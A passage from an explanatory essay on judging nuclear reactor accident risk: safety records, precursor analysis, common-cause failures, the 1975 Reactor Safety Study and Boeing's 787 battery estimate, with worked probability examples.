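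The NRC later estimated that the corrosion had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 during the year before it was discovered. The plant would therefore have had no accident from this cause in about 994 of 1,000 such years. Death rates and accident counts show no difference between the years when acid was corroding the lid and the years when the lid was sound.

### How flaws and repairs distort the record

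By April 1986, large RBMKs had run for roughly 80 reactor-years without an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only accident rates above about one per 27 reactor-years. Each of those years counted as evidence of safety, even though all the reactors had the flawed control rods.

Suppose 20 reactors share a flaw, and a trigger turns it into an accident once per 1,000 reactor-years on average. There is a 74% chance that all 20 will run for 15 years without an accident. If an accident then destroys one reactor in year 16 and engineers repair the other 19, the safety record gets worse even though the danger has fallen.

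| End of year | Accidents on record | Real rate of accidents from this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | none in 300 reactor-years | 1 per 1,000 reactor-years |
| 16, after the repairs | 1 in 320 reactor-years | zero |
| 46 | 1 in 890 reactor-years | zero |

The reactors' accident record looks worst just after the flaw that caused the accident has been repaired. If the reactors also share another flaw that nothing has triggered yet, the record overstates the danger from the repaired flaw and omits the danger from the other. The recorded total doesn't show which error is larger.

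Deleting accidents whose causes engineers have fixed corrects the record only if they have fixed the flaw at every plant in the group. French engineers strengthened their flood defences after the Blayais flood, but Fukushima's stayed as they were. Repairs can also lose their effect. The IAEA warned that the more enriched RBMK fuel would keep its safety benefit only if operators didn't run it for longer, which they had an economic reason to do.

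Repairing a flaw also doesn't change the organizations that overlooked it. If a company or regulator still tends to ignore warnings, as happened before all three accidents, an old accident is still evidence of how that organization will handle the next flaw. Leaving Chernobyl out of the count because the control rods have since been changed would discard that evidence.

### Were the flaws obvious only in hindsight?

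A sceptic could object that investigators always find a warning if they look for one after an accident. Engineers at any large plant raise many concerns, most of which are not followed by an accident, and nobody goes back to collect those. A flaw that seems obvious in an investigator's report may have been one of hundreds of open questions at the time.

The control rods at Chernobyl are a good example of a design flaw that existed before the accident. A letter from the time of the Ignalina tests, translated in Forgotten Chernobyl, reports that lowering 24 emergency rods together added at most 0.03β of reactivity, far less than the 1β at which power can rise uncontrollably. An engineer could reasonably have thought this a minor defect. Research after the accident showed that the effect depended heavily on how many rods were already in the core. With the equivalent of only seven inserted, an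 emergency shutdown would have sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

The warnings at Fukushima were also imperfect. The 2002 opinion concerned a much smaller earthquake than the one that occurred, and TEPCO had reason to call the science unsettled. But the wave TEPCO calculated was about as high as the real one, and the company could have moved some generators or made their rooms watertight without being certain about earthquakes.

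Hindsight is much less of a concern with Three Mile Island, because Babcock & Wilcox engineers described the mechanism before the accident. They based their description on an actual event and asked for a clear instruction to operators. At Chernobyl, the Soviet commission found that the design broke several of the safety rules in force when the Soviet authorities approved it. Those rules required an emergency system that could stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably.

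The objection is mainly about blame. If nobody could have recognized these flaws, the people involved were less at fault, but the flaws still existed during the years without an accident. A flaw that nobody could have noticed makes a clean record more misleading, because people then have no warning that the record understates the risk.

### Learning from accidents that didn't happen

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to assess every worrying event by the same method, whether or not it led to harm. The NRC has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event came to core damage.

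NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would end in core damage. They mark whatever failed as "failed" in a computer model of the plant and leave everything else with its usual chance of failing. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

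Suppose a plant that loses outside power has two backup generators, each with a 3% chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump with a 5% chance. The core is damaged only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If one generator was already broken when the power failed, the chance is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670.

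Now suppose the generator was broken for three months but the outside power never failed. If it fails once every 30 years on average, the chance of losing it in any three months is about 1 in 120. The broken generator therefore added

(0.0015 − 0.000045) ÷ 120 ≈ 0.000012

or about 12 chances in a million. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it added at least 1 in a million, so this one would qualify even though nothing happened. It calls an event important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. For disturbances, the threshold for a precursor is sometimes higher than 1 in a million, which keeps out most routine shutdowns.

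The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors in 2024. Analysts closely examined 24 of the 165 event reports that plant owners had filed and judged nine to be precursors. Inspectors found the tenth, a generator failure at Waterford in Louisiana, for which the owner had filed no report. Six of the ten involved faults affecting emergency diesel generators, and some had lasted for months. At Catawba in South Carolina, a fault in a generator room's ventilation had existed for 274 days.

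The programme counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began. However, two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and one more serious event could have changed the total risk considerably. Hunter takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that safety management and oversight are working. The trend is consistent with that, but with so few serious events, a moderate increase in risk could easily go unnoticed.

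Tracking precursors makes much better use of operating experience than counting accidents, because it can show which equipment keeps failing even in years without core damage. The 16 generator precursors in the three years to 2024 tied the programme's record for a three-year period, and engineers can investigate them without waiting for an accident.

The programme can assess a flaw only once it has begun to show. An emergency generator in a low basement may pass every test for forty years because it is never tested under water. Before 2011, a similar event-based programme could have calculated the risk from each broken generator at Fukushima and still missed the risk of flooding. The NRC could not include the hole at Davis-Besse in its calculations until workers found it, and by then the acid had been corroding the lid for years.

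## Whether a record carries over to a changed design

The owner of Davis-Besse replaced the reactor's corroded lid before restarting it, so part of that plant's record comes from a lid it no longer uses. New designs raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Engineers may have changed the fuel, pumps and containment since the recorded accidents, but the accident-free years also came from the old equipment.

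### Why old records can overstate the risk

In its 2010 comparison of energy risks, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reported that the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release had fallen 1,600-fold between early Generation I reactors and the Generation III and III+ plants then under construction. Engineers calculate such frequencies from how likely components are to fail, so the reduction was not measured from accident records.

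The fall occurred because core damage became less likely and plants became better at containing it. According to the agency, core damage in the early 1960s could well have led to a large release, but by the time of its report a release was about ten times less likely than core damage. Anyone who assumes that every meltdown would be another Chernobyl, which had no strong containment, ignores that improvement.

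Some newer plants have passive cooling, which relies on gravity and the natural rise of hot fluid instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to remove its decay heat for three days without outside power or diesel generators. The Fukushima reactors melted after a flood disabled their generators, so judging an AP1000 by that accident would probably overstate the danger of a power cut.

The 1,600-fold figure compares reactors as originally designed. The agency notes that owners have since made many of the older reactors safer, for example at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, so the gap between a new reactor and an old one still running is smaller than 1,600-fold.

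The agency relied on calculations because large releases are so rare that "reliance on statistics of events is not possible". A year later, three reactors at Fukushima melted down. The accident showed how badly engineers could misjudge a hazard, though it didn't disprove the agency's figure for new designs, because the Fukushima reactors were older ones.

Such omissions matter most for the safest designs. Suppose engineers calculate 1,600 large releases per million reactor-years for an old design and one for a new design. If both calculations leave out a type of flood that would cause another ten, the true figures are 1,610 and 11. The new design is still much safer, but by a factor of about 146 instead of 1,600.

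### Why old records can understate the risk

New safety equipment doesn't always work as intended. Unit 1 at Fukushima already had a partly passive cooling system, which condensed steam and returned the water to the reactor by gravity. After the tsunami cut the power, its valves were closed, and the staff did not realize for hours that the system had stopped cooling the reactor.

A new coolant can bring new kinds of accident. Japan's Monju reactor used liquid sodium, which stays liquid without high pressure but burns in air. In December 1995, about four months after Monju first supplied electricity, the flowing sodium broke the sheath of a temperature sensor, and hundreds of kilograms leaked and caught fire. The sodium was not radioactive, and nobody was hurt. The safety record of water-cooled plants could not have shown how likely such a fire was.

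Monju was also very new. Machines often have more faults in their first years, when mistakes in manufacture, assembly and training show up. Of the six core melt events on Raju's list (counting Fukushima once), four happened within two and a half years of the reactor first supplying electricity: Saint-Laurent in 1969, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald.

Only about a quarter of the reactor-years up to 1989 came from reactors in their first three years. If age made no difference, the chance of at least four of the five events up to 1989 falling in those years would be only about 2%. This test is rough because it is easy to choose a convenient cut-off after seeing the dates, but it suggests that a record made up mostly of mature plants could understate the risk in a new plant's first years.

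Builders may lack experience too. In 2007, the French company EDF began building its first EPR, at Flamanville, after more than a decade without starting a new reactor. The French regulator later reported that the steel in the top and bottom of the reactor vessel contained too much carbon, which made it less tough, and inspectors found faulty welds in the main steam pipes. The reactor did not supply electricity until December 2024. These faults do not appear in accident records because people found them before the reactor started.

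### Regulation is part of the record

A safety record depends on both the machine and the rules for building, inspecting and running it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives regulators part of the credit for nuclear power's safety. It also argues against applying Chernobyl's record to OECD countries, because their plants use safer technology and their regulation is stricter. If so, a country that loosens its rules can't assume its plants will remain as safe as their record suggests.

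Suppose a fault like the corrosion at Davis-Besse develops once per 100 reactor-years on average, and each year that it goes unnoticed carries a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage. If inspectors find the fault after one year, it causes about one core damage accident per 17,000 reactor-years. If inspectors at identical reactors take five years to find it, it causes about one per 3,300 reactor-years, five times the rate.

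The same applies when a government shortens its licensing reviews, or when a company exports a reactor to a country with less experienced inspectors. Engineers sometimes call equipment with a long service history "proven in use", but that history is good evidence only if the new conditions resemble the old ones.

OECD membership was a poor guide to the quality of regulation. Japan had belonged to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1972, but its regulator had not required TEPCO to act on warnings about tsunami risk before the Fukushima accident. Stricter rules can also make an old record overstate current risk. This may now be true of Japan, which replaced its regulator after the accident.

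### Counting old accidents and old safe years

Downer (2017) states in a footnote to *The Aviation Paradox* that if accidents are irrelevant to a reactor's safety, so are "non-accidents". Someone who dismisses Chernobyl because its design is obsolete must therefore also dismiss the safe years of other RBMKs and of every other obsolete design.

Counting only a changed design's own record can leave very little evidence. The six AP1000s in China and the United States have run for about 40 reactor-years. By the rule of three, 40 reactor-years without core damage exclude only core damage rates above about one per 13 reactor-years. Westinghouse calculates a rate of one per 2 million reactor-years.

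If new designs are too different for the safe operation of older reactors to count in their favour, opponents of nuclear power shouldn't use Jacobson's 1.5% figure against those designs, because it is based on meltdowns in older reactors.

Most records are partly relevant to a changed design. Doubts about their relevance should make the estimated accident rate less certain without lowering it. Suppose an old design had two accidents in 10,000 reactor-years, and engineers judge each year of that experience to be worth a tenth of a year with the new design. They should then count the old record as 0.2 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. The estimated rate is still one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, but there is less evidence behind it.

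If engineers have removed the cause of an accident and changed little else, however, an analyst can exclude that accident and still count the safe years as evidence about other causes. For example, redesigning the RBMK's control rods did not make its pumps any less well tested. But to exclude the accident, the analyst needs evidence that the repair works and hasn't introduced a new flaw, not just that the accident happened a long time ago.

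### How accidents are explained away

After Fukushima, many officials, engineers and journalists argued that the accident was not evidence against nuclear power in general. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, sorts their arguments into four groups and answers each:

- The plant did not really fail, because the tsunami was larger than anything its designers had planned for. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that the outcome could be considered a "success". Downer replies that predicting the worst flood is part of assessing a plant's safety.
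- The accident was not relevant elsewhere, because the reactors were old or Japanese regulation was unusually weak. Downer replies that 23 American plants used the same General Electric design, and that regulators had repeatedly reviewed it and declared it safe.
- The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules. Downer replies that people always break some rules, so an assessment that assumes otherwise is wrong.
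- The assessment was flawed, but experts have now corrected it. Downer accepts that assessments improve, but replies that nobody knows how many errors remain.

Claims that an accident at one reactor is irrelevant to others have proved unreliable. In 1983, four years after Three Mile Island, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a similar meltdown was "practically impossible" in an RBMK. An RBMK at Chernobyl exploded three years later, and Western experts then said the accident had little to do with their own reactors.

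The strongest version of the claim concerns the plant's age. The British columnist George Monbiot wrote that using Fukushima to argue against modern reactors was like using the Hindenburg, an airship that burned in 1937, to argue against modern air travel. Downer (*In the Shadow of Tomioka*, 2014) concedes that newer reactors may be safer, but answers that "these are not the reactors we have" and that 32 reactors of the Fukushima type were still running. He adds that rebuilding an old plant might be easier than making it much more resistant to earthquakes.

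Monbiot and Downer mostly discuss different decisions. The Fukushima plant's age is a good reason not to assume that a new reactor would be equally dangerous, but it is no reason to think that similar old reactors are safe to keep open.

Collins, who worked in the British nuclear industry, objects in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (2022) that Downer treats ordinary engineering as a set of excuses. Every dam or bridge that collapsed had a design that somebody had judged safe. Engineers investigated the causes and improved later designs, and nobody concluded that people should stop building dams and bridges. Collins sees no reason to treat reactors differently.

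However, Collins agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate accident rates as low as one per million reactor-years, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Collins guesses that the lowest rate anyone can calculate is around one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Collins is right that a convenient explanation can still be true, and that investigating an accident is not the same as excusing it. But the comparison with dams is weakened by the fact that dam engineers have had many more chances than reactor engineers to see whether their improvements work. By Collins's figures, about ten dams a year have failed in the United States alone. Reactors have had six core melt events in more than half a century.

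Downer's examples are good evidence against confident promises of safety, but they don't show that newer reactors are no safer than older ones. It would help to know whether the people who call an accident exceptional had identified that kind of plant as dangerous beforehand. The World Nuclear Association had not, and was vouching for every Western design two months before Fukushima.

### Why airliners are easier to judge

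Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* tries to explain why regulators can judge a new airliner's safety before it carries passengers, and argues that the same approach doesn't work for reactors. Supporters of nuclear power sometimes cite the success with airliners, which are also complex and dangerous.

American regulators require each safety-critical aircraft system to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Showing this with a single test unit would take over 114,000 years. The guideline for new reactors is about as strict, allowing no more than one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, or 876 million hours.

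On paper, manufacturers reach such figures by testing parts and multiplying their probabilities of failure. That works only if the failures are independent, and they often aren't. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so if one engine is hit by a bird, the other is more likely to be hit too. Downer argues that these calculations shouldn't be able to predict such low failure rates, yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as predicted.

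His explanation is that regulators really rely on the service history of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly. For example, they put electronic flight controls and new composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Regulators can therefore check that the changes are small and assume the new model will be about as reliable as the last one.

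The lessons of accidents also last longer when designs change slowly. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in the 1950s, investigators found cracks at the corners of the windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Later airliners had rounded windows, and the lesson still applied because the basic design stayed much the same.

Reactors have far less service history, and their designs vary more. They use different coolants, come from many manufacturers, and have features adapted to local hazards such as floods and earthquakes. Downer writes that the roughly 400 reactors running in 2011 would have had too little operating experience to confirm the accident rates regulators require, even if all had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident.

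The comparison makes airliners look slightly safer than they are, because the billion-hour standard applies to individual systems, and whole aircraft crash much more often. People know so much about airliner safety partly because there have been enough crashes to learn from, and few people would accept learning about reactors in the same way.

Downer also uses Concorde as evidence that a radically new design is less reliable. That may be true, but Concorde's single crash is too little evidence to show it, for the same reason Downer gives for distrusting reactor records.

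### France's standardized reactors

France's reactors are the closest nuclear equivalent to a fleet of similar airliners. Starting in the 1970s, EDF built 58 water-cooled reactors in three main sizes: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. Because one company operates so many similar plants, a lesson from one reactor often applies to dozens of others.

France has too few reactor-years to confirm a very low accident rate. Raju counts 1,874 by the end of 2012, including those from older gas-cooled reactors. Running about 57 reactors for another 13 years would bring the total to roughly 2,600. Even if all of those reactor-years had come from one design without a core melt, they would rule out only rates above about one per 870 reactor-years, which is more than a hundred times the guideline for new plants.

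Smaller faults are a better test of whether experience carries over. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux, one of its newest plants, and then similar cracks at other reactors. The four largest reactors and many of the 1,300-megawatt ones were much more affected than the 900-megawatt ones, which EDF attributed largely to the layout of the pipes. Decades of running the older reactors had revealed little about pipes with a different layout.

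The French reactor fleet partly supports Downer's argument. It is too small to establish a severe accident rate, and a modest design change was enough to make older experience misleading. But standardization helped engineers work out which other reactors to inspect. It also meant that many reactors could have the same fault at once, and EDF had to shut down a large part of the fleet for inspections and repairs.

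### How much of the old record to count

Engineers often believe, without being certain, that a new design is better than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a way to reason about this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They study software, but the same question arises for pumps and reactors. They note that assessors have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to judge new ones, and that this is harder to do for software. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. It is also conservative, meaning that it aims to avoid giving the new system too much credit.

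How far an old design's safety record applies to a new design depends on how confident engineers are that the new design is no worse. Suppose the record gives 95% confidence that the old design's accident rate is below some limit, and engineers are 90% confident that the new design is no worse. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the engineers can be only 85% confident that the new design is below the limit. More experience with the old design could raise this to 90% at most, because the remaining doubt is about the new design.

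Even a small chance that a new design has a flaw can account for most of its expected accident rate. Suppose engineers know that the old design has one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. They are 99% sure that the new design has the same rate, but there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw. The table shows the new design's expected accident rate, as a multiple of the old rate, for two possible flaws.

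| Accident-free reactor-years with the new design | If the possible flaw causes one accident per 100 reactor-years | If it causes one per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 times the old rate | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 4.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 500 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1.0 times | 1.4 times |

At first, the 1% chance of the more severe flaw contributes ten times as much risk as everything else. But a flaw that severe would probably cause an accident within a few hundred reactor-years, so the probability that it exists falls fairly quickly if none occurs. The milder flaw adds less risk at first but is much harder to rule out, because even if it exists, there is a 61% chance of no accident in 500 reactor-years.

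If everyone is certain that a new design is no worse than the old one, treating the two as the same is cautious before the new design has run, but it can become too optimistic afterwards.

Suppose the old design is equally likely to have an accident rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years or one per 100. The new design has the same rate in the first case, but in the second case engineers have reduced it to one per 1,000. The new design then runs for 500 reactor-years without an accident. An analyst who uses the old design's two possible rates will be more than 99% sure that the new design has the lower one, because at one per 100 an accident would probably have happened by now. With the correct rates, the analyst should be only 62% sure, and the expected accident rate is five times what the analyst would calculate from the old rates.

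The improvement made the bad case less dangerous but also harder to detect. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs to know what the engineers changed and how the new design could still fail, neither of which is in the old accident record.

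## Calculated accident risk and the tests behind it

Engineers can study how a new design might fail before it has an operating record. They can calculate how often its parts would fail in a combination that damages the core, or switch off a real reactor's cooling and measure what happens. The calculation, called probabilistic risk assessment, produces the core damage frequencies for reactors such as the EPR and the AP1000.

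### From a power cut to a death toll

Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, called initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of outside power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree ends with the core safe or damaged.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Two backup generators should then start, but 1 time in 100 they both fail. A steam-driven pump can still cool the core, but it fails 1 time in 20. The staff then have a short time to restore the power, and 1 time in 4 they are too late. The path on which everything fails has a frequency of

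0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.00000625 per year

or about once in 160,000 years.

The figure of 1 in 100 for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Both generators are lost only if A and B both fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing. Generator A fails if it doesn't start, stops running or is out of service for repairs, so the analyst adds those chances, which is accurate enough when they are small. If they are 4%, 3% and 3% for each generator, each fails 1 time in 10, and both fail 1 time in 100.

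Engineers estimate the chance that an individual part will fail mostly from test and maintenance records. The method is attractive because pumps and valves fail often enough to count, even though reactor cores don't. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100. The chance of the accident is one in a million, which is far too low to measure, but engineers can easily study each failure separately.

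To get the core damage frequency, analysts do this for every initiating event and add the results:

core damage frequency = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃ + …

Here each λ is the frequency of one initiating event, and the matching p is the chance that the protections against it fail.

Some studies calculate only how often the core would be damaged, while others also calculate how often the containment would fail. The Areva figures that Raju reports for the EPR imply that about 11% of core damage accidents would lead to large releases. The most complete studies also model how the wind would spread the radioactive material, what doses people would receive and how many would die. If 1 in 10 of the core damage accidents in the example led to a large release, and a release killed 100 people on average, this path would cause about one death every 16,000 years.

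A real plant has so many parts that there may be billions of possible paths, so analysts have to discard most of them. They also have to simplify. In an event tree, a valve is either open or closed, but as Lewis and colleagues point out, real valves sometimes leak, and fires can be small or large. Errors can also multiply, so if all four numbers in the example were three times too low, the result would be 81 times too low.

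### When the generators fail together

The chance that both generators fail is 1 in 100 only if their failures are independent. But they may share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew or a basement. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose that 1 time in 100 when the plant needs its generators, something such as contaminated fuel disables all of them. If each generator still fails 1 time in 10 overall, it must fail 1 time in 11 on the other 99 occasions. With n generators, the chance that all of them fail is

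0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)ⁿ

| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with the common cause | Share of the risk from the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 55% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 93% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 | 99% |

With two generators, the common cause accounts for more than half the risk. A fourth generator makes almost no difference, and adding more can't bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 100. The plant would gain much more from a backup that uses different fuel. Records of individual generators wouldn't show the problem, because each one fails 1 time in 10 whether or not there is a common cause.

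Raju's naive figure of 1 in 100 billion for the loss of 12 of Fukushima's 13 generators leaves out common causes in the same way. It treats each generator's 1 in 10 chance of failing as independent:

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹

If a flood high enough to disable 12 of the generators occurs once in 1,000 years, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, or 85 million times the naive figure. Making every generator ten times as reliable would still leave the chance at about 1 in 1,000.

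Risk analysts knew about this problem long before 2011. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues listed the main common causes, including fires, earthquakes, sabotage, human error, floods and tsunamis. They thought the best protection was to defend the plant against each one directly.

Without considering a tsunami, an analyst could have estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of all the generators failing together by assuming that 1% of each generator's failures came from unknown causes that would disable the others too. That estimate would have been more realistic, but it wouldn't have shown that the generators needed to be moved uphill.

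The event that starts an accident can also disable the protections against it. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the usual calculation leaves this out by assuming that protections are no more likely to be out of action when they are needed than at any other time.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and its backup systems are out of action 0.1% of the time. The usual calculation gives one core damage accident in 20,000 years. But if a tenth of the power cuts come from storms that also disable the backups 5% of the time, the frequency is

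0.05 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.000295 per year

or about once in 3,400 years, six times as often.

Wortman and colleagues' argument is a good reason to distrust a calculated core damage frequency when nobody has looked for connections like the one between storms and generator failures. But their conclusion that regulators shouldn't use the measure at all goes too far, because an analyst who knows about the storms can give them a separate event tree with its own failure probabilities. The connection can also reduce the risk, for example if staff postpone generator repairs when a hurricane is coming.

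### The study of 1975

Early estimates of reactor risk were extremely optimistic. In 1966, according to Raju, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, assuming that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. In late 1971, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the chance of a major core damage accident at one in 100 million per reactor-year.

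The commission then paid for a much more thorough calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led a team of sixty scientists with a budget of three million dollars, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*. The team produced the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 5,000 times the rate the commission's staff had suggested in 1971. Yet critics mostly remember the study for making reactors look too safe.

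The study seemed reassuring mainly because it predicted that few accidents would kill many people. In its press release, the NRC put the annual chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. It also said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

Many scientists objected, and so did Morris Udall, an influential congressman. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. They called the method sound but criticized how Rasmussen's team had used it:

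- The team had too few data for many components, and had taken much of its data on human error from outside the nuclear industry.
- It had sometimes used wrong statistical methods, and its calculations were very hard to follow.
- It had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures.
- The executive summary, the only part most people read, played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty.

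Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure the uncertainty was greater than the study had stated. Some errors made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the study didn't account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. At the time, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, which by the rule of three could exclude only rates above one core melt per 100 reactor-years.

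In a policy statement on 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the group's findings and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the review's chairman, sent the statement to a licensing appeal board with a survey of how NRC staff had used the study. The survey found only three uses that needed reconsidering, so the withdrawal had little effect on licensing.

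Four days after the policy statement, NRC commissioner Gilinsky (1979) proposed, in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, a short public explanation of why the agency licensed reactors. He expected it to "lean heavily on the safety record to date" and on the agency's reviews of design and construction. No commercial light-water reactor in the United States had had a core melt by then, but Three Mile Island melted down nine weeks later.

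### What Rasmussen's team foresaw and missed

The Three Mile Island accident restored the Reactor Safety Study's reputation. The NRC's own history describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident", and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with "prophetically identifying" weaknesses that led to the accident.

Engineers had worried most about a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed a lot to the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this finding. The Three Mile Island accident six months later involved all three. It began with a routine disturbance and a leaking valve, and the operators' mistakes made it much worse.

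But "prophetically" is too strong, because the study pointed to the right kind of accident but did not describe the one at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had not analysed a reactor by Babcock & Wilcox, which built the one there, and the clearest warnings came from engineers who had studied the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

The study had also treated fire as a minor risk. On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final version came out, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned through electrical cables and disabled several safety systems that should have been independent. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. The only pump that could still add water was too small to cool the reactor for long, but the staff repaired the valves in time.

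Builders had put cables for different safety systems closer together than the rules allowed. A calculation based on the design documents would have wrongly treated those systems as separate. The fire also showed an error in the opposite direction. The study had not counted improvisation by the staff, which saved the reactor.

Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their report and put the chance that it would have ended in a core melt at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues objected to how they had done this. The last four relief valves had failed after 5.5 hours, and the team had treated this as a random failure with an average time of 5.5 hours. On that assumption, the chance of an earlier failure, when the core was producing more heat, was

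1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 63%

In fact the valves ran on compressed air, and the operators had used them so often that the air had run out. Lewis and colleagues wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

The NRC returned to probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island, and by February 1984 it had published draft guidance on using the results in regulation. The method has been part of American reactor regulation ever since, although the best-known assessment had misjudged the importance of fire.

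### Why the 787's batteries failed so early

Boeing's risk estimate for the batteries in its 787 airliner shows that a calculation can be wrong even when engineers have considered the right failure. Two batteries emitted smoke within 52,000 flight hours, which discredited the estimate. The 787 was the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, so Boeing had no service record to draw on. American regulators had warned in 2006 that such batteries were much more prone to overheating from internal faults than older types.

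Boeing estimated that a cell in a 787 battery would release smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fire in a parked 787 in Boston, traces this estimate to data from the Japanese battery maker GS Yuasa. About 14,000 of the company's industrial cells, made in a similar way to the 787 cells, had been in service without a failure.

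The sample may well have been large enough. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million battery-hours without a failure to show that a battery would fail less than once in 10 million hours. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so that is 240 million cell-hours, which the industrial cells would have reached in about two years of continuous use. The weak point was the assumption that cells in an airliner would behave like cells in industrial equipment. GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the two kinds of cell were used, or in what surroundings.

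Boeing had also underestimated how much damage one faulty cell could do. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a single cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and its neighbours warmed up but didn't fail. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would affect only one cell and that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it designed the system to make overcharging extremely unlikely. In Boston, one cell short-circuited without any overcharging, the heat spread to the other seven, and a mechanic found flames coming from the battery.

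GS Yuasa had done the nail test only once, on an early version of the battery without electrical grounding. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the second incident, found that the test had not reproduced conditions in the aircraft and that the safety assessment had not considered heat spreading from cell to cell. The board counted three overheating incidents in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate at least 120 times Boeing's estimate.

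Manufacturing faults may have contributed too. NTSB investigators who visited the factory found that welding could leave debris inside cells and that inspectors couldn't reliably detect it. A component's failure rate depends on manufacturing quality, which can change after an analyst has finished the calculation.

Boeing insulated the cells better, put each battery in a steel enclosure and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure and duct were useful partly because they didn't depend on anyone knowing how often a cell would fail.

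### Using the ranking without trusting the total

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment say that finding weak points is more important than calculating the total risk accurately. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with one-way valves was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one type of reactor. By 1978, engineers had addressed it in the affected reactors, without having to wait for an accident. The repair was worthwhile whether the true chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

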